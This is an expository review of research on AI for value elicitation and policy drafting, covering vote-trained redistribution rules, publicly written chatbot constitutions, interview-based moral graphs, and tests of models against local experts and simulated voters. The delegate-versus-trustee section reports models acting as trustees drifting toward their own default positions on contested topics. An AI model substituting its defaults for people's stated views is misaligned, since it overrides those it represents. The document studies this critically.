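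In *Deep mechanism design*, Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025) review the AI Economist, which used a formula to set taxes in a simulated world. Artificial agents gathered wood and stone, traded them, built houses and paid taxes. Another system set the tax rates to maximise total income multiplied by equality, measured with the Gini coefficient, a standard index of inequality. If equality is one minus the Gini coefficient and average benefit stands in for income, the three water rules score about 3.5, 4.7 and 5.0, so C again scores highest. But if C gave every district only 4.5, B would score higher, whereas C would still be best under maximin.

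The AI Economist arrived at tax rates above 50% for every income level, with the highest rates, up to 80%, for people on lower incomes. Tacchetti and colleagues doubt this would be politically acceptable. They suggest simulated agents may respond to taxes differently from people, who rely on rules of thumb and dislike losses more than they like equal gains. The formula also had no term for whether anybody would accept the result.

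### Learning from votes

Researchers can avoid choosing a formula by letting a system learn which rules people vote for. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, did this with an online investment game for real money. In each round, four players received coins, put as many as they liked into a common fund and kept the rest. The game multiplied the fund by 1.6, and a redistribution rule divided it among the players. One player received 10 coins every round, and the other three each received the same amount, from 2 to 10 coins depending on the group.

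The study used three familiar rules for comparison. A strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally, and a libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what they put in. A liberal egalitarian rule pays players in proportion to the share of their own coins they contribute, so someone who gives 2 coins out of 2 gets twice as much as someone who gives 5 out of 10. If the richer player gives 5 of her 10 coins and the three poorer players each give both of their coins, the fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

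| | Richer player gets back | Each poorer player gets back | Richer player ends the round with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 3.2 | 13.0 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the richer player would have done better to keep all 10 coins. This fits the results of a first experiment with 756 players. When players started with unequal amounts, the poorer ones quickly learned to contribute under this rule, but the richer player's contributions didn't rise, which left less in the fund.

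To find a more popular rule, Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people played and voted. Another network then tried out rules on these imitation players and learned to win more of their votes. The researchers tested the result with new human players and used their data to improve the imitations for the next cycle. The final rule resembled the liberal egalitarian one, except that players got almost nothing back unless they contributed about half of their coins.

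In the main experiment, 2,508 people played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under one of the familiar rules, then voted for the one they wanted to play again. The AI's rule won 66.2% of the votes against the strict egalitarian rule, 60.8% against the libertarian rule and 54.5% against the liberal egalitarian rule. In the most unequal groups, it had no reliable advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule.

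Koster and colleagues also trained a version of the system on simulated players who cared only about their own earnings. In unequal groups, its rule paid mostly the three poorer players, who had enough votes to approve it. But the richer player soon stopped contributing, the whole group earned less, and 57.2% of 736 people preferred the original AI rule. They also trained 61 former players for about an hour to divide the fund, and paid them £2 for every vote they won. In a new group of 244 players, 63.3% preferred the AI's rule to the trained players' divisions.

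The votes in this study are informative because people had played under both rules, if only for a few minutes, and had no reason to vote strategically. A town can't try two water rules for ten summers each and then choose. The players also came from online platforms in Britain and the United States, earned at most £8, and knew nobody in their group. The system set payouts in a game with one kind of decision, so the results show that votes can train a system to find a popular rule for a small, well-defined problem. Koster and colleagues present the method as a research tool and reject the idea of an "AI government" that makes policy without people.

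The method shares the main weakness of majority voting. In the three-district town, a system trained only to win votes would propose rule A. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this danger, though it was less serious in their game because the disadvantaged players outnumbered the advantaged one. They suggest adding protection for minorities to the system's objective, but this would bring back the problem of choosing a formula.

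Later work reduced the role of the researchers' own guesses. Tacchetti and colleagues describe a method that starts from a random rule. People try two versions of the rule and vote, the system learns from the votes, and the process repeats. After about seven cycles, it produced a rule that was more popular than strong rules designed by people. Tacchetti and colleagues warn that participants who know their votes will train the system may vote to influence it. They also think votes leave out too much of democracy, including deliberation and leadership, and hope that AI can help people reach agreement by talking. Researchers have begun to test this with AI-written group statements.

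People also have to be able to understand the laws they must obey. *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024) reports a similar experiment with a resource that runs out if players don't give enough back. The system learned to be generous when the resource was plentiful and to temporarily give less to players who kept everything. After studying its behaviour, the researchers wrote an explainable version that performed about as well and was more popular with players. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends this to many overlapping local pools, which are closer to a river with several canals. It also turns the learned policy into simple rules, but it uses only simulated players, so no people have voted on those rules.

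### Principles written by the public

Members of the public can also state values in words. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked Americans to write principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment, which builds on Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method for training its Claude models on a written constitution.

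The 1,002 participants were representative of US adults in age, gender, income and region, except that the researchers excluded people who had never heard of generative AI. On Polis, a platform where people vote on one another's short statements, they submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After removing duplicates, nonsense and statements outside the scope of the exercise, the researchers had 275 left. The software divided participants into two opinion groups according to how they had voted, and each statement received a score:

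score = (share of group 1 that agrees) × (share of group 2 that agrees)

A statement supported by everyone in the larger group but only 60% of the smaller one would score 0.60. The researchers kept statements that scored above about 0.723, so one that 85% of each group supported would narrowly miss, at 0.7225. They chose this threshold only because it produced 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, which made the two easier to compare.

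The score protects minorities better than a simple majority does. Suppose that in the three-district town, 90% of each district's residents support any rule that gives them at least 5 points, and 10% support any rule that gives them less. If each district counts as a group, rule A scores 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009, rule B scores 0.081 and rule C scores 0.729. But Polis forms its groups from voting patterns, so a minority too small or scattered to form its own group doesn't get this protection. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, since principles that most participants choose also govern those who disagree.

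The researchers influenced the text at several other points. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to do so. They also merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions for choosing between two answers. Huang and colleagues disclosed these choices and published the data, so others can check them.

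About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in the company's. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The model trained on the public constitution showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test. The two models scored nearly the same in mathematics and language, and human raters found them about equally helpful and harmless.

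The public's principles made the model's answers to opinion surveys match those of every American political group slightly less well, by two to three percentage points, probably because the model more often declined to give an opinion. The participants had written rules for a chatbot, and people who want an impartial assistant don't necessarily want a neutral water rule, so a town would need to ask its residents about water.

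Short principles with broad support also tend to be vague. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) criticises the public constitution for principles such as "Choose the response that has the most good qualities". Few people would oppose that principle, but it is too vague for a drafter to use. Principles can also conflict, and Huang and colleagues left the model to decide between them. They had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that research had still not examined how closely models trained this way follow individual principles.

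The experiment has had more influence on writing about AI than on practice. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) treats it as proof that public constitution-making is technically feasible and suggests that public bodies could interpret such principles through concrete cases. But *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds that AI companies have explored democratic methods but do not seem to have meaningfully adopted them.

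More recent proposals try to keep disagreement in the text. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes a constitution for national AI models that participants would revise repeatedly, with Denmark as the example. Each provision would have one of three labels. "Settled" means discussion ended without serious objections. "Contested" means a group still disagrees, so its version appears beside the main one with equal standing. "Underdetermined" means the drafters deliberately left the matter open until someone applies the text.

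A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement survives informed discussion, is shared by a group rather than held only by individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. In the river town, a dispute over whether to water the oldest fields first or take turns could qualify, but a dispute over the river gauge reading could not. The same body should write both versions, because otherwise a minority's text could lose just for being badly drafted. Beltoft and colleagues leave open what a model should do with a contested provision. The model might present the range of positions, use the main version unless told otherwise, or refer the matter to a person.

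Beltoft and colleagues simulated the process with artificial agents to test whether hostile participants could ruin the constitution. The constitution remained stable when half of the citizens had bad intentions, as long as people with good intentions held 75% of the seats on the deliberating body. The simulation does not show how a real town could find well-intentioned people to fill those seats. Beltoft and colleagues also concede that whoever designs the first procedure makes value judgements that nobody has yet authorised democratically.

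### Values drawn out by interview

Klingefjord and his co-authors tried to get more specific values by asking people about their own choices. They define a value as something a person pays attention to when choosing because it matters in itself. For example, a gardener sharing water with her neighbours might check whether the pump works, which is merely practical, and consider whether an older neighbour can count on his harvest, which is a value in their sense.

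The study used OpenAI's language model GPT-4 to interview a representative sample of 500 Americans. Each person picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot. The questions were about a Christian girl considering an abortion, a ten-year-old who refuses to do his homework, and the weapons that rioters at the US Capitol used on 6 January 2021. If a participant answered with a slogan, the interviewer asked what good thing lay behind it or when they had last acted on it. The model then wrote a "values card" with a title, a short summary and a list of things to pay attention to, which the participant could edit. Almost all participants (97%) arrived at a card, including people who began with slogans such as "Abortion is murder".

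GPT-4 then wrote short stories in which a person moved from one value to another, and participants judged whether that person had become wiser. If most said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that situation. The resulting "moral graph" had 85 values and 100 arrows. To find the leading values, the researchers used PageRank, a method developed for ranking web pages, which counts indirect support. If one participant considers B wiser than A, and another considers C wiser than B, the first judgement also raises C's score.

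This method can give weight to experience without anyone choosing experts in advance. Among participants who had considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy". It rose towards the top of the PageRank list as more people took part, but fell slightly when the researchers counted only direct votes. This is one example, but it suggests how the knowledge of a few rice growers might count in a much larger survey.

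About 89% of participants felt well represented, and the same share thought their own value had ended up in a fair position in the graph. Comparison groups that used Polis gave lower ratings on every relevant question. These ratings came from people who had just used the method, and agreeing with a card about oneself is a much weaker endorsement than accepting a law. Klingefjord and colleagues didn't train a model on the graph in this study, so nobody could judge how a model would have used it.

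They also wanted the values to apply to new situations. Participants chose cards written for another question about as often as cards written for their own (38.3% against 38.2%), which Klingefjord and colleagues count in favour of their method. It could also mean that some cards were too general to give different guidance on an abortion than on homework. Klingefjord and colleagues criticise the public constitution for the same fault.

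The model's part in the process is a larger concern. GPT-4 conducted the interviews, worded the cards and wrote stories intended to make each change look like a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that a convincing story could sway participants, and that more research is needed to establish how much. If a town used this process, the model's default values could enter the specification meant to replace them. A human interviewer could also introduce their own values, but probably not into every interview, as the model could.

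Interviews also can't remove a real conflict of interest. A gardener and a rice grower might both come to value "helping every family plan for a dry year", but they would still compete for the same 200 litres. Klingefjord and colleagues expect such conflicts to appear as cycles in the graph, where no value ranks highest, and suggest settling them another way, such as by voting.

### Mirroring wishes or judging interests

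People sometimes want things that will harm them later. Suppose most of the town's residents want to water their lawns in August, although this will dry out their wells within ten years. A drafter could act as a delegate, who does what people say they want, or as a trustee, who judges what is in their interest. Edmund Burke defended the trustee's role in 1774, when he told the voters of Bristol that a representative who gave up his judgement for their opinion would be betraying them.

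Fulay, Zhu and Bakker (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested what models do in the two roles. They had GPT-4o invent 100 American voters with detailed biographies. Four models, two from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, then voted for each of them on two kinds of proposal. Some concerned topics on which experts largely agree, such as vaccination and carbon emissions, and others were contested, such as immigration and the minimum wage. As a delegate, the model predicted how the person would vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good a yes and a no would be for that person. In one version it gave each option a score from 0 to 100 for six periods of five years and combined the scores:

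total = u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + δ³u₄ + δ⁴u₅ + δ⁵u₆

Here u₁ to u₆ are the scores, and δ is a number up to 1 that determines how much the future counts. Suppose a ban on watering lawns scores 30, 40, 60, 70, 70 and 70 for one resident, and no ban scores 60, 50, 40, 30, 30 and 30. If δ is 1, the ban wins by 340 to 240. If δ is 0.5, the ban loses by about 80 to 102, so whoever sets δ may decide the vote.

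When trustees gave most weight to the long term, they moved closer to expert opinion on most topics with an expert consensus. The share of invented voters who supported restricting carbon emissions rose from 68% to 98% with Claude Sonnet, and from 75% to 100% with GPT-4o. But on contested topics, the trustees moved towards the models' default positions. Support for more immigration rose from 59% to 77% with Claude Sonnet, and from 66% to 98% with GPT-4o. Across all contested topics, trustees agreed with the model's default more often than delegates did, by 15 percentage points with Claude Sonnet and 20 with GPT-4o. The votes of Republican and low-income profiles changed the most.

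Fulay and colleagues see a trade-off between better-informed decisions and respect for people's own views. However, the models' defaults already agreed with the experts on every consensus topic, so the study can't show whether the trustee reasoned its way to the expert view or just returned to its default. The voters were also invented, so nobody could check whether the delegate had predicted their votes correctly or whether the trustee had served their interests. Newer models have since replaced the four in the study and may behave differently.

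Even so, a clerk who tells the model to draft "in the residents' best interests" is asking it to act as a trustee, and may not notice. For the water rule, the council could request one draft based on what residents said they want and another based on the model's view of their long-term interests. If only the second bans lawn watering, the councillors can ask for the well measurements behind the ban and show them to the people with lawns. If the second also abolishes the old fields' priority, measurements won't settle whether it should, and the model may just be following its defaults.

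## Tests of models' policy choices against local experts and simulated votes

Researchers can more easily tell whether a model is following its defaults when people who know a place have faced the same choice. They have compared models' policy choices with those of local experts, and have had models vote as residents of real cities. Most of these tests used models released between 2023 and early 2025, and newer ones could do better or worse. Studies from 2026 have measured how closely more recent models' values match those of particular countries.

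### Homelessness policy in four cities

Le Coz, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *What Would an LLM Do?*, tested models on homelessness policy with a benchmark of 170 scenarios. In each scenario, a non-profit must choose among four policies. Barcelona, Johannesburg, Macau and South Bend, Indiana, have 40 scenarios each, and the other ten belong to no particular city. In one scenario, Barcelona has 24 million euros of European recovery money. The non-profit can recommend 92 small homes made from shipping containers, permanent flats in neighbouring towns, 600 rent vouchers with job coaching, or a land trust with cooperative flats and urban farms.

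The policies carry labels from the Capability Approach, a theory developed by the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum. It judges how well people are doing by what they are actually able to do and be, and not by their income or possessions. A free clinic, for example, adds little to the life of someone whom its staff turn away. Nussbaum lists ten central capabilities:

- life
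- bodily health
- bodily integrity, which includes safety from assault
- senses, imagination and thought
- emotions
- practical reason, the ability to form and reflect on a plan for one's own life
- affiliation, the ability to live with others and be treated as their equal
- concern for other species
- play
- control over one's environment, which includes political participation and property

Someone with no home can lack most of these at once. A shelter bed protects her health but may not stop neighbours from crossing the street to avoid her.

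Two experts each from Barcelona, Johannesburg and South Bend ranked the four policies in ten of their city's scenarios. Macau had no experts. Six models, from IBM's small Granite 3.1 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1, answered the same questions. Most of the published comparison with the experts concerns GPT-4.1. A random pick would match an expert's first choice 25% of the time.

For full rankings, Le Coz and colleagues used Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of options at a time:

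τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Four policies make six pairs. If two people agree on the order of four pairs and disagree on two, τ is (4 − 2) / 6 = 0.33.

| | Same first choice: GPT-4.1 and the experts | Same first choice: the two experts | τ: GPT-4.1 and the experts | τ: the two experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 50% | 50% | 0.32 | 0.23 |
| Johannesburg | 55% | 50% | 0.28 | 0.50 |
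| South Bend | 50% | 20% | 0.22 | 0.17 |

GPT-4.1's first choices matched the experts' at least as often as the experts' matched each other's. But the experts are a weak standard of comparison, at least in South Bend, where they made the same first choice in only two of ten scenarios. No single set of answers could have matched the two of them more than 60% of the time on average. In Johannesburg, the two experts' full rankings were much closer to each other than to GPT-4.1's, perhaps because the experts shared knowledge of the city that the model lacked. However, each city had only ten scenarios, so one different answer would change the experts' agreement by ten percentage points.

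On the ten scenarios tied to no city, GPT-4.1 made the same first choice as the South Bend expert 60% of the time, the Barcelona expert 40% and the Johannesburg expert 20%. One possible explanation is that American writing on homelessness dominated the training text. Le Coz and colleagues present this only as a hypothesis, because the experts may also differ in their general views on policy. The gap between South Bend and Johannesburg is four answers out of ten. A standard test for small samples gives about a one-in-six chance of a gap at least that large if the model is equally likely to agree with both experts.

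### Safety before belonging

GPT-4.1 more often picked policies that protect life, bodily health and bodily integrity, while the experts favoured policies that support practical reason and affiliation, such as skills training or peer support. In a South Bend scenario about people who live in their cars, GPT-4.1 chose a monitored car park where they could sleep safely, and the expert chose grants to convert buildings into rooms for them. The experts also considered local causes of exclusion, such as ethnicity in South Africa and membership of a religious minority in South Bend.

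The model's choice isn't necessarily worse, since a person sleeping in a car may be attacked tonight and converting a room takes months. But a council that asks a model for one draft may get the car park and never consider the rooms. Asking a second model may not help much, because the models other than Granite made the same first choice about 70% to 80% of the time. Their written justifications were more alike than their full rankings, so two models can give similar reasons but rank the remaining options differently.

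For the Johannesburg scenarios, Le Coz and colleagues added two sentences naming the city and asking the model to take the location into account. Four models, none of them from OpenAI, then agreed more often with the city's primary expert, even on scenarios that already described local conditions. This is encouraging because a clerk could add such an instruction in seconds, but the result rests on one expert and 20 scenarios. The model would still lack any local knowledge that was in neither its training nor the request, for example that people in a certain district refuse to use a shelter because of something that happened there years ago.

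GPT-4.1 also wrote nearly all the scenarios. The researchers wrote the first one with experts in Barcelona, and people reviewed the ones the model generated. Le Coz and colleagues argue that this does not make the test circular, because choosing among policies is a different task from writing them. That is a fair point about the choices, but the experts could only rank the four policies they were given and could not propose a fifth, so the model in effect set the agenda. The scenarios were also all in English, which is not the language of local politics in Barcelona or Macau.

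GPT-4.1 was released in April 2025 and is several generations behind OpenAI's current models. Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test with newer models.

### Simulated outcomes in Barcelona

Le Coz and colleagues also tried to find out whether the model's or the expert's policies would work better. They used an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many simple artificial people act by fixed rules. Each of 80 artificial residents had 14 needs, from food to self-esteem, each with a satisfaction level between 0 and 1 that fell over time. Every simulated hour, each resident chose one of 11 actions, such as going to a reception centre, begging or sleeping in the street. A table set how much each action satisfied each need.

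To simulate a policy, another language model, DeepSeek-R1, read it and adjusted at least two to four numbers in this table, usually by 0.01 to 0.03. For example, a reception centre might then satisfy hunger by 0.53 instead of 0.50. The researchers ran two simulated months ten times with the original table and ten times with each changed one. They did this for three scenarios in which GPT-4.1 and the Barcelona expert had chosen differently. The results below show the change in average satisfaction compared with no policy.

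| | Safety: GPT-4.1's policy | Safety: expert's policy | Belonging: GPT-4.1's policy | Belonging: expert's policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario 1 | +0.032 | +0.026 | +0.021 | −0.036 |
| Scenario 3 | +0.031 | +0.030 | +0.012 | +0.009 |
| Scenario 5 | +0.031 | +0.029 | +0.014 | −0.016 |

GPT-4.1's policies did slightly better on every need, which Le Coz and colleagues count in favour of using models for policy ideas. The result for belonging is surprising, because it was the experts who tended to favour affiliation. The expert in Barcelona could have been wrong about how to achieve it, but the starting table may also explain the result. In the version printed in the paper, begging does as much for "employment" as education does, and no action satisfies the need for family at all, so a policy that reunites somebody with her sister could hardly raise her score.

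The statistical tests also compared each policy with no policy, not with the other policy. In scenarios 3 and 5, the gain in belonging from GPT-4.1's policy could have been due to chance. Because DeepSeek-R1 determined which numbers each policy would change, the simulation partly measures one language model's assessment of policies selected by another. Nobody has compared the results with what happened to homeless people in Barcelona.

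### Ranking people who need housing

Under any housing policy, someone has to decide who gets the next available place. St. Louis, like other US cities, puts the most vulnerable households first. That is a local political choice, and priorities differ elsewhere. Medical triage, for example, often favors the patients who would benefit most.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025), in *Street-Level AI*, compared models with people on this task. They showed eight models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, ten pairs of household profiles based on St. Louis records. One household in each pair would get long-term transitional housing and the other an emergency shelter. In an earlier study, 458 people recruited online had made the same choices. The researchers scored each model like this:

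outcome score = 100 × (choices that favour the household less likely to become homeless again) / (all choices)

A score of 0 means the model always put the more vulnerable household first. When the models saw only predictions of each household's risk, seven of the eight leaned towards the household with better prospects. GPT-3.5, the exception, scored 6. When they saw only facts such as income and disability, they followed neither principle consistently, and neither did the people in the earlier study. If a city gives a model risk predictions without stating its own principle, the model's choices could therefore follow the opposite principle.

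Pokharel and colleagues then used confidential questionnaires from 1,584 real households. They did not want to send this data to an outside company, so they ran two small models, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B, on their own computers. The models judged a random 40% of all possible pairs, and an algorithm combined these judgements into a ranking. Each model did this twice for single adults, families and young people.

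The two rankings by the same model often had little in common, possibly because the model gave weight to different answers each time. Their correlation, which would be 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.03 to 0.48. Among single adults, living in a car moved people up in one of Llama's rankings and down in the other. The models' rankings also had low correlations with the two official scoring systems, between −0.20 and 0.22.

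A low correlation with the official scores isn't necessarily a fault, because critics consider one of the two systems biased against some groups and the researchers hadn't given the models its scoring rules. Pokharel and colleagues therefore also tested how well each ranking predicted whom caseworkers had helped, by calculating how often it placed a household that received intensive help above one that didn't. A random ranking would score 0.5. For single adults, the better official system scored 0.69, Llama 0.62 and DeepSeek about 0.52. For families and young people, all the rankings scored between 0.51 and 0.57, partly because help also depends on which homes are available.

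The disagreement between two runs is harder to excuse, since a family's place in the queue would depend on which run the office kept. Larger models may be more consistent. In the test with ten pairs, the models mostly gave the same answer when shown a pair again. But GPT-4, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek 7B are all at least two years old, and the study can't show how a leading model would rank 698 families. A council can avoid much of the risk by writing the criteria and their weights into the rule, where residents can read and dispute them.

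### A transit referendum with simulated residents

A simulated resident is a model instructed to answer or vote as a member of a given community would. *Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (Yan, Dai and Nie, 2025) used simulated residents to hold referendums on public transport in Chicago and Houston. Each of the 27 proposals combined a bus fare of $0.75, $1.25 or $1.75, a sales tax of 0.5%, 1% or 1.5%, and a fee of $0, $0.50 or $1 for each car trip.

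Chicago had one agent for each of its 77 community areas, and Houston had one for each of its 88 "super neighborhoods". The agents were instructed to vote in their community's interest after considering disposable income, money left for non-essentials, and how easily residents could reach work, shops or a doctor. Their prompt also included each policy's travel times and costs, taken from a planning model that uses equations to predict who will drive and who will take the bus.

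Yan and colleagues tried three voting rules in Chicago with OpenAI's GPT-4o. Under ranked-choice voting, each agent ranked five policies. If no policy had a majority of first choices, the researchers eliminated the one with the fewest and moved its votes to those agents' next choices, repeating this until one policy had a majority. Under the second rule, each agent approved exactly five policies, and under the third, any number. The same policy won under all three rules. They then repeated the ranked-choice vote ten times with GPT-4o and ten times with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

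| | Sales tax | Bus fare | Fee per car trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago: present policy | 1.0% | $1.25 | none |
| Chicago: planning model's choice for the highest total benefit | 1.5% | $0.75 | $0.50 |
| Chicago: planning model's choice for the worst-off traveller | 1.5% | $0.75 | $1.00 |
| Chicago: winner with GPT-4o (10 of 10 rounds) | 1.0% | $0.75 | $0.50 |
| Chicago: most frequent winner with Claude 3.5 Sonnet (6 of 10) | 0.5% | $0.75 | $0.50 |
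| Houston: planning model's choice | 1.5% | $0.75 | $1.00 |
| Houston: winner with GPT-4o (10 of 10) | 0.5% | $0.75 | $1.00 |

The agents chose lower taxes than the planning model in every case. In Houston the gap was one percentage point, although their other choices matched the model's. Yan and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o's lower tax in Houston may reflect implicit knowledge of the city's politics. That is possible, but the Houston agents also voted for the highest fee on car trips, in a city where about 4% of travellers use public transport. Daily car commuters would pay $2 a day. It is hard to believe that Houston voters would approve this in a real referendum, though only a survey or a vote could settle it. The two cities' agents also received different travel figures, so the difference in their votes may not come from knowledge of local politics.

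The choice of language model mattered about as much as the choice of city. In Chicago, the votes of GPT-4o's agents were about as concentrated as an even split among 7 of the 27 policies, while those of Claude's agents were closer to an even split among 16. When Yan and colleagues added local data on incomes and travel, Claude's winning policies all included a 0.5% tax and GPT-4o's all included a 1% tax. A city's answer would have depended on which model it used, with nothing to indicate which answer was closer to its residents' views.

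Giving the agents neighbourhood data also made little difference. A single agent representing the average Chicagoan produced the same winners, in the same eight-to-two split, as 77 agents with local data. GPT-4o's agents for poor areas favoured lower taxes, as one would expect. But in the study's statistical analysis, the gap in preferred sales tax between an area with no low-income households and one with only low-income households was about 0.03 percentage points. Real residents of Chicago's richest and poorest areas probably disagree by more than that.

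### Why agreement with a planning model proves little

Yan and colleagues take some reassurance from how close the winning policies came to the planning model's choices. But the planning model uses its own equations to calculate which policy would benefit travellers most, and doesn't include anyone's opinion. Yan and colleagues began the study because such calculations often recommend policies that the public then rejects. The simulated residents are meant to correct that fault, so if they agree with the planning model, they may simply have the same fault.

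The two results aren't independent either. Before voting, the agents read the planning model's travel times and costs, and the prompt pointed them to income and access, which are also in the planning model's equations. Agreement may therefore show only that the agents understood the numbers. Several policies also scored nearly as well as the best one, so the agents could vote for a policy that scored close to the planning model's choice without much insight.

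The disagreement about taxes is just as hard to interpret. The agents' votes may reflect a real dislike of taxes that the equations leave out, or GPT-4o and Claude may be repeating complaints about taxes from stories about referendums. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared the votes with surveys of actual residents. Both models date from 2024, so a new test should also include current ones, whose votes would need the same comparison.

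### Simulated voters beside real ones

*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) compared models' votes with human votes. In an online experiment, 180 students had divided an imaginary budget of 60,000 Swiss francs among 24 projects in Zurich. The researchers gave the same task to 180 agents using GPT-4 Turbo and 180 using LLaMA-2, both 2023 models.

Agents that knew only that they were students in Zurich ranked the projects rather differently from the students. For GPT-4, τ was 0.39 (about 70% of project pairs in the same order). When each agent received a description of one student's stated preferences, τ rose to 0.54 (about 77% of pairs). LLaMA-2's ranking was unrelated to the students' when its agents had no descriptions, and only weakly related when they did (τ = 0.12). Individual choices were harder to match, and even with descriptions, a GPT-4 agent and the student it represented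 typically had only about two of their five chosen projects in common.

The agents were also too similar to one another. When voters could approve any number of projects, the students approved anywhere from 2 to all 24, with a median of 10, while GPT-4's median was 5. Without descriptions, GPT-4 strongly favoured transport projects, especially bicycle lanes, perhaps because of a stereotype about students. With descriptions, its agents voted for their own district and favourite type of project more often than the students did. In the seaside town, a simulated bar owner might likewise vote only in the bar's interest, whereas a real one could also have a baby who is woken by scooters.

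Irrelevant details also changed the result. When Yang and colleagues reversed the projects' identification numbers, some of the projects GPT-4 had ranked lowest moved up. Each agent still gave a convincing reason for its vote, so reading the answers one at a time would not have revealed the problem.

*FlockVote* (2025) describes a simulation of 1,000 voters in each of the seven swing states in the 2024 US election, mostly using a Qwen model from before the election. The simulation had Donald Trump winning six of the seven states, and he won all seven. Because the states tend to move together, this is closer to one correct forecast than to six, and guessing that Trump would win every state would have been more accurate.

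A simulation can also get the totals right but be wrong about which groups support a policy. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) summarises earlier work by Bisbee and others, who found that simulated survey answers could match the population's averages but varied far too little. Nearly half of the statistical relationships between people's characteristics and their answers differed significantly from those in the human data, and in a third of cases they ran in the opposite direction. In a transit vote, a simulation could predict overall support for a tax correctly but put rich and poor neighbourhoods on the wrong sides. A council that used it to decide whom to compensate would then choose the wrong people.

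More recent work reports similar problems. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) found substantial evidence that simulated citizens do not reliably reproduce how opinions differ between groups. Even agents built from real respondents' records failed to match the first wave of a real poll. The paper recommends treating simulating a population and finding arguments as separate uses and testing each one separately. This seems sensible for a council. Simulated residents could point out that a 10 p.m. limit would hurt the wedding hall, which the clerk can check with a phone call, but the council would need to ask real residents to learn how many of them care about the hall.

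### Cultural values in newer models

Most research on geographic bias in models compares their answers with those of people in large opinion surveys. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) reviews this work and reports that early studies consistently found models' answers closest to those of people in the United States and in English-speaking and Protestant European populations. Changing the language of the question did not reliably reduce this bias. Naming a country often did, more so for countries whose languages are common in the training text.

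Their own study used four models from 2026: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-Plus. They asked each model what share of a country's adults would give each answer to ten questions from the World Values Survey, which has measured people's values around the world for decades. The models' estimates placed each of 40 countries on a map with one axis running from traditional values, such as religion and obedience, to secular ones, and another from a concern with economic and physical security to tolerance, equality and participation.

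When the researchers named a country but no year, the models generally placed it close to its most recent position in the survey. This is considerably better than the early studies found, although those mostly didn't name a country. The placements still tended to lag several years behind the survey. The models also underestimated how much countries had changed, but overstated change in countries that had hardly moved.

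They did worst with countries that had changed direction. To identify these, Daryani and colleagues calculated how straight each country's path across the map had been:

straightness = distance from first to last position / total distance travelled

A country that moved 3 units towards secular values and then 2 units back would score 1/5 = 0.2, while one that never reversed direction would score 1. Seven of the 40 countries appeared to have reversed direction according to this score and a related measure, and the models rarely reproduced the reversal. Someone using a model to draft family law in such a country could therefore get a text suited to the society the country seemed to be becoming ten years ago.

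A position on this map is also a national average, which combines seaside towns with the capital, and none of the ten questions is about noise at night. A model could place Spain perfectly on the map and still draft quiet hours that start at 10 p.m. for a town where people eat dinner at eleven.

A model that describes a country's values correctly may also not follow them in its work. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of open models that found almost no correlation (a median of 0.04) between the values a model expressed on a questionnaire and those in its free-text answers about concrete situations. *GYROval*'s own test asked twenty models to choose between two legitimate courses of action in scenarios on various topics. The framing of the question could shift a model's score by more than a fifth of the scale, but the models' order on the scale stayed much the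 same, even when eleven of them answered in Russian. Such a test could help a government compare suppliers, but a single score is a poor guide to how a model will handle a particular bill.

Some cultural errors would not show up on any scale. Zaghouani uses the term "concept collapse" for treating political ideas from different societies as equivalent because their names look alike in translation. The Arabic word *shura* means consultation, but it also involves religious and communal authority, which "deliberation" in Western democratic theory does not. Zaghouani argues this point but has not measured how often models make the mistake. If a model translated a request for a *shura* committee as one for a deliberative panel, it might draft a body of residents chosen by lot and leave out the elders whose agreement people were waiting for.

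## Deliberation experiments and public consultations in which AI writes the synthesis

A council that doesn't trust simulated residents can ask real ones, but someone then has to synthesise their answers. If 300 people in the seaside town each write a paragraph about noise, the councillors will probably read a summary, and whoever writes it decides which complaints reach them. Researchers have tested AI models as the writer with groups of about five people, and governments have used them on consultations with thousands of participants.

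### How the Habermas Machine works

The best-known experiments come from Google DeepMind. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system trained to write a "group statement" that people with opposing views would endorse, called the Habermas Machine after the philosopher. Like a caucus mediator, it collects each side's views in private and then makes a proposal, so the participants never talk to one another.

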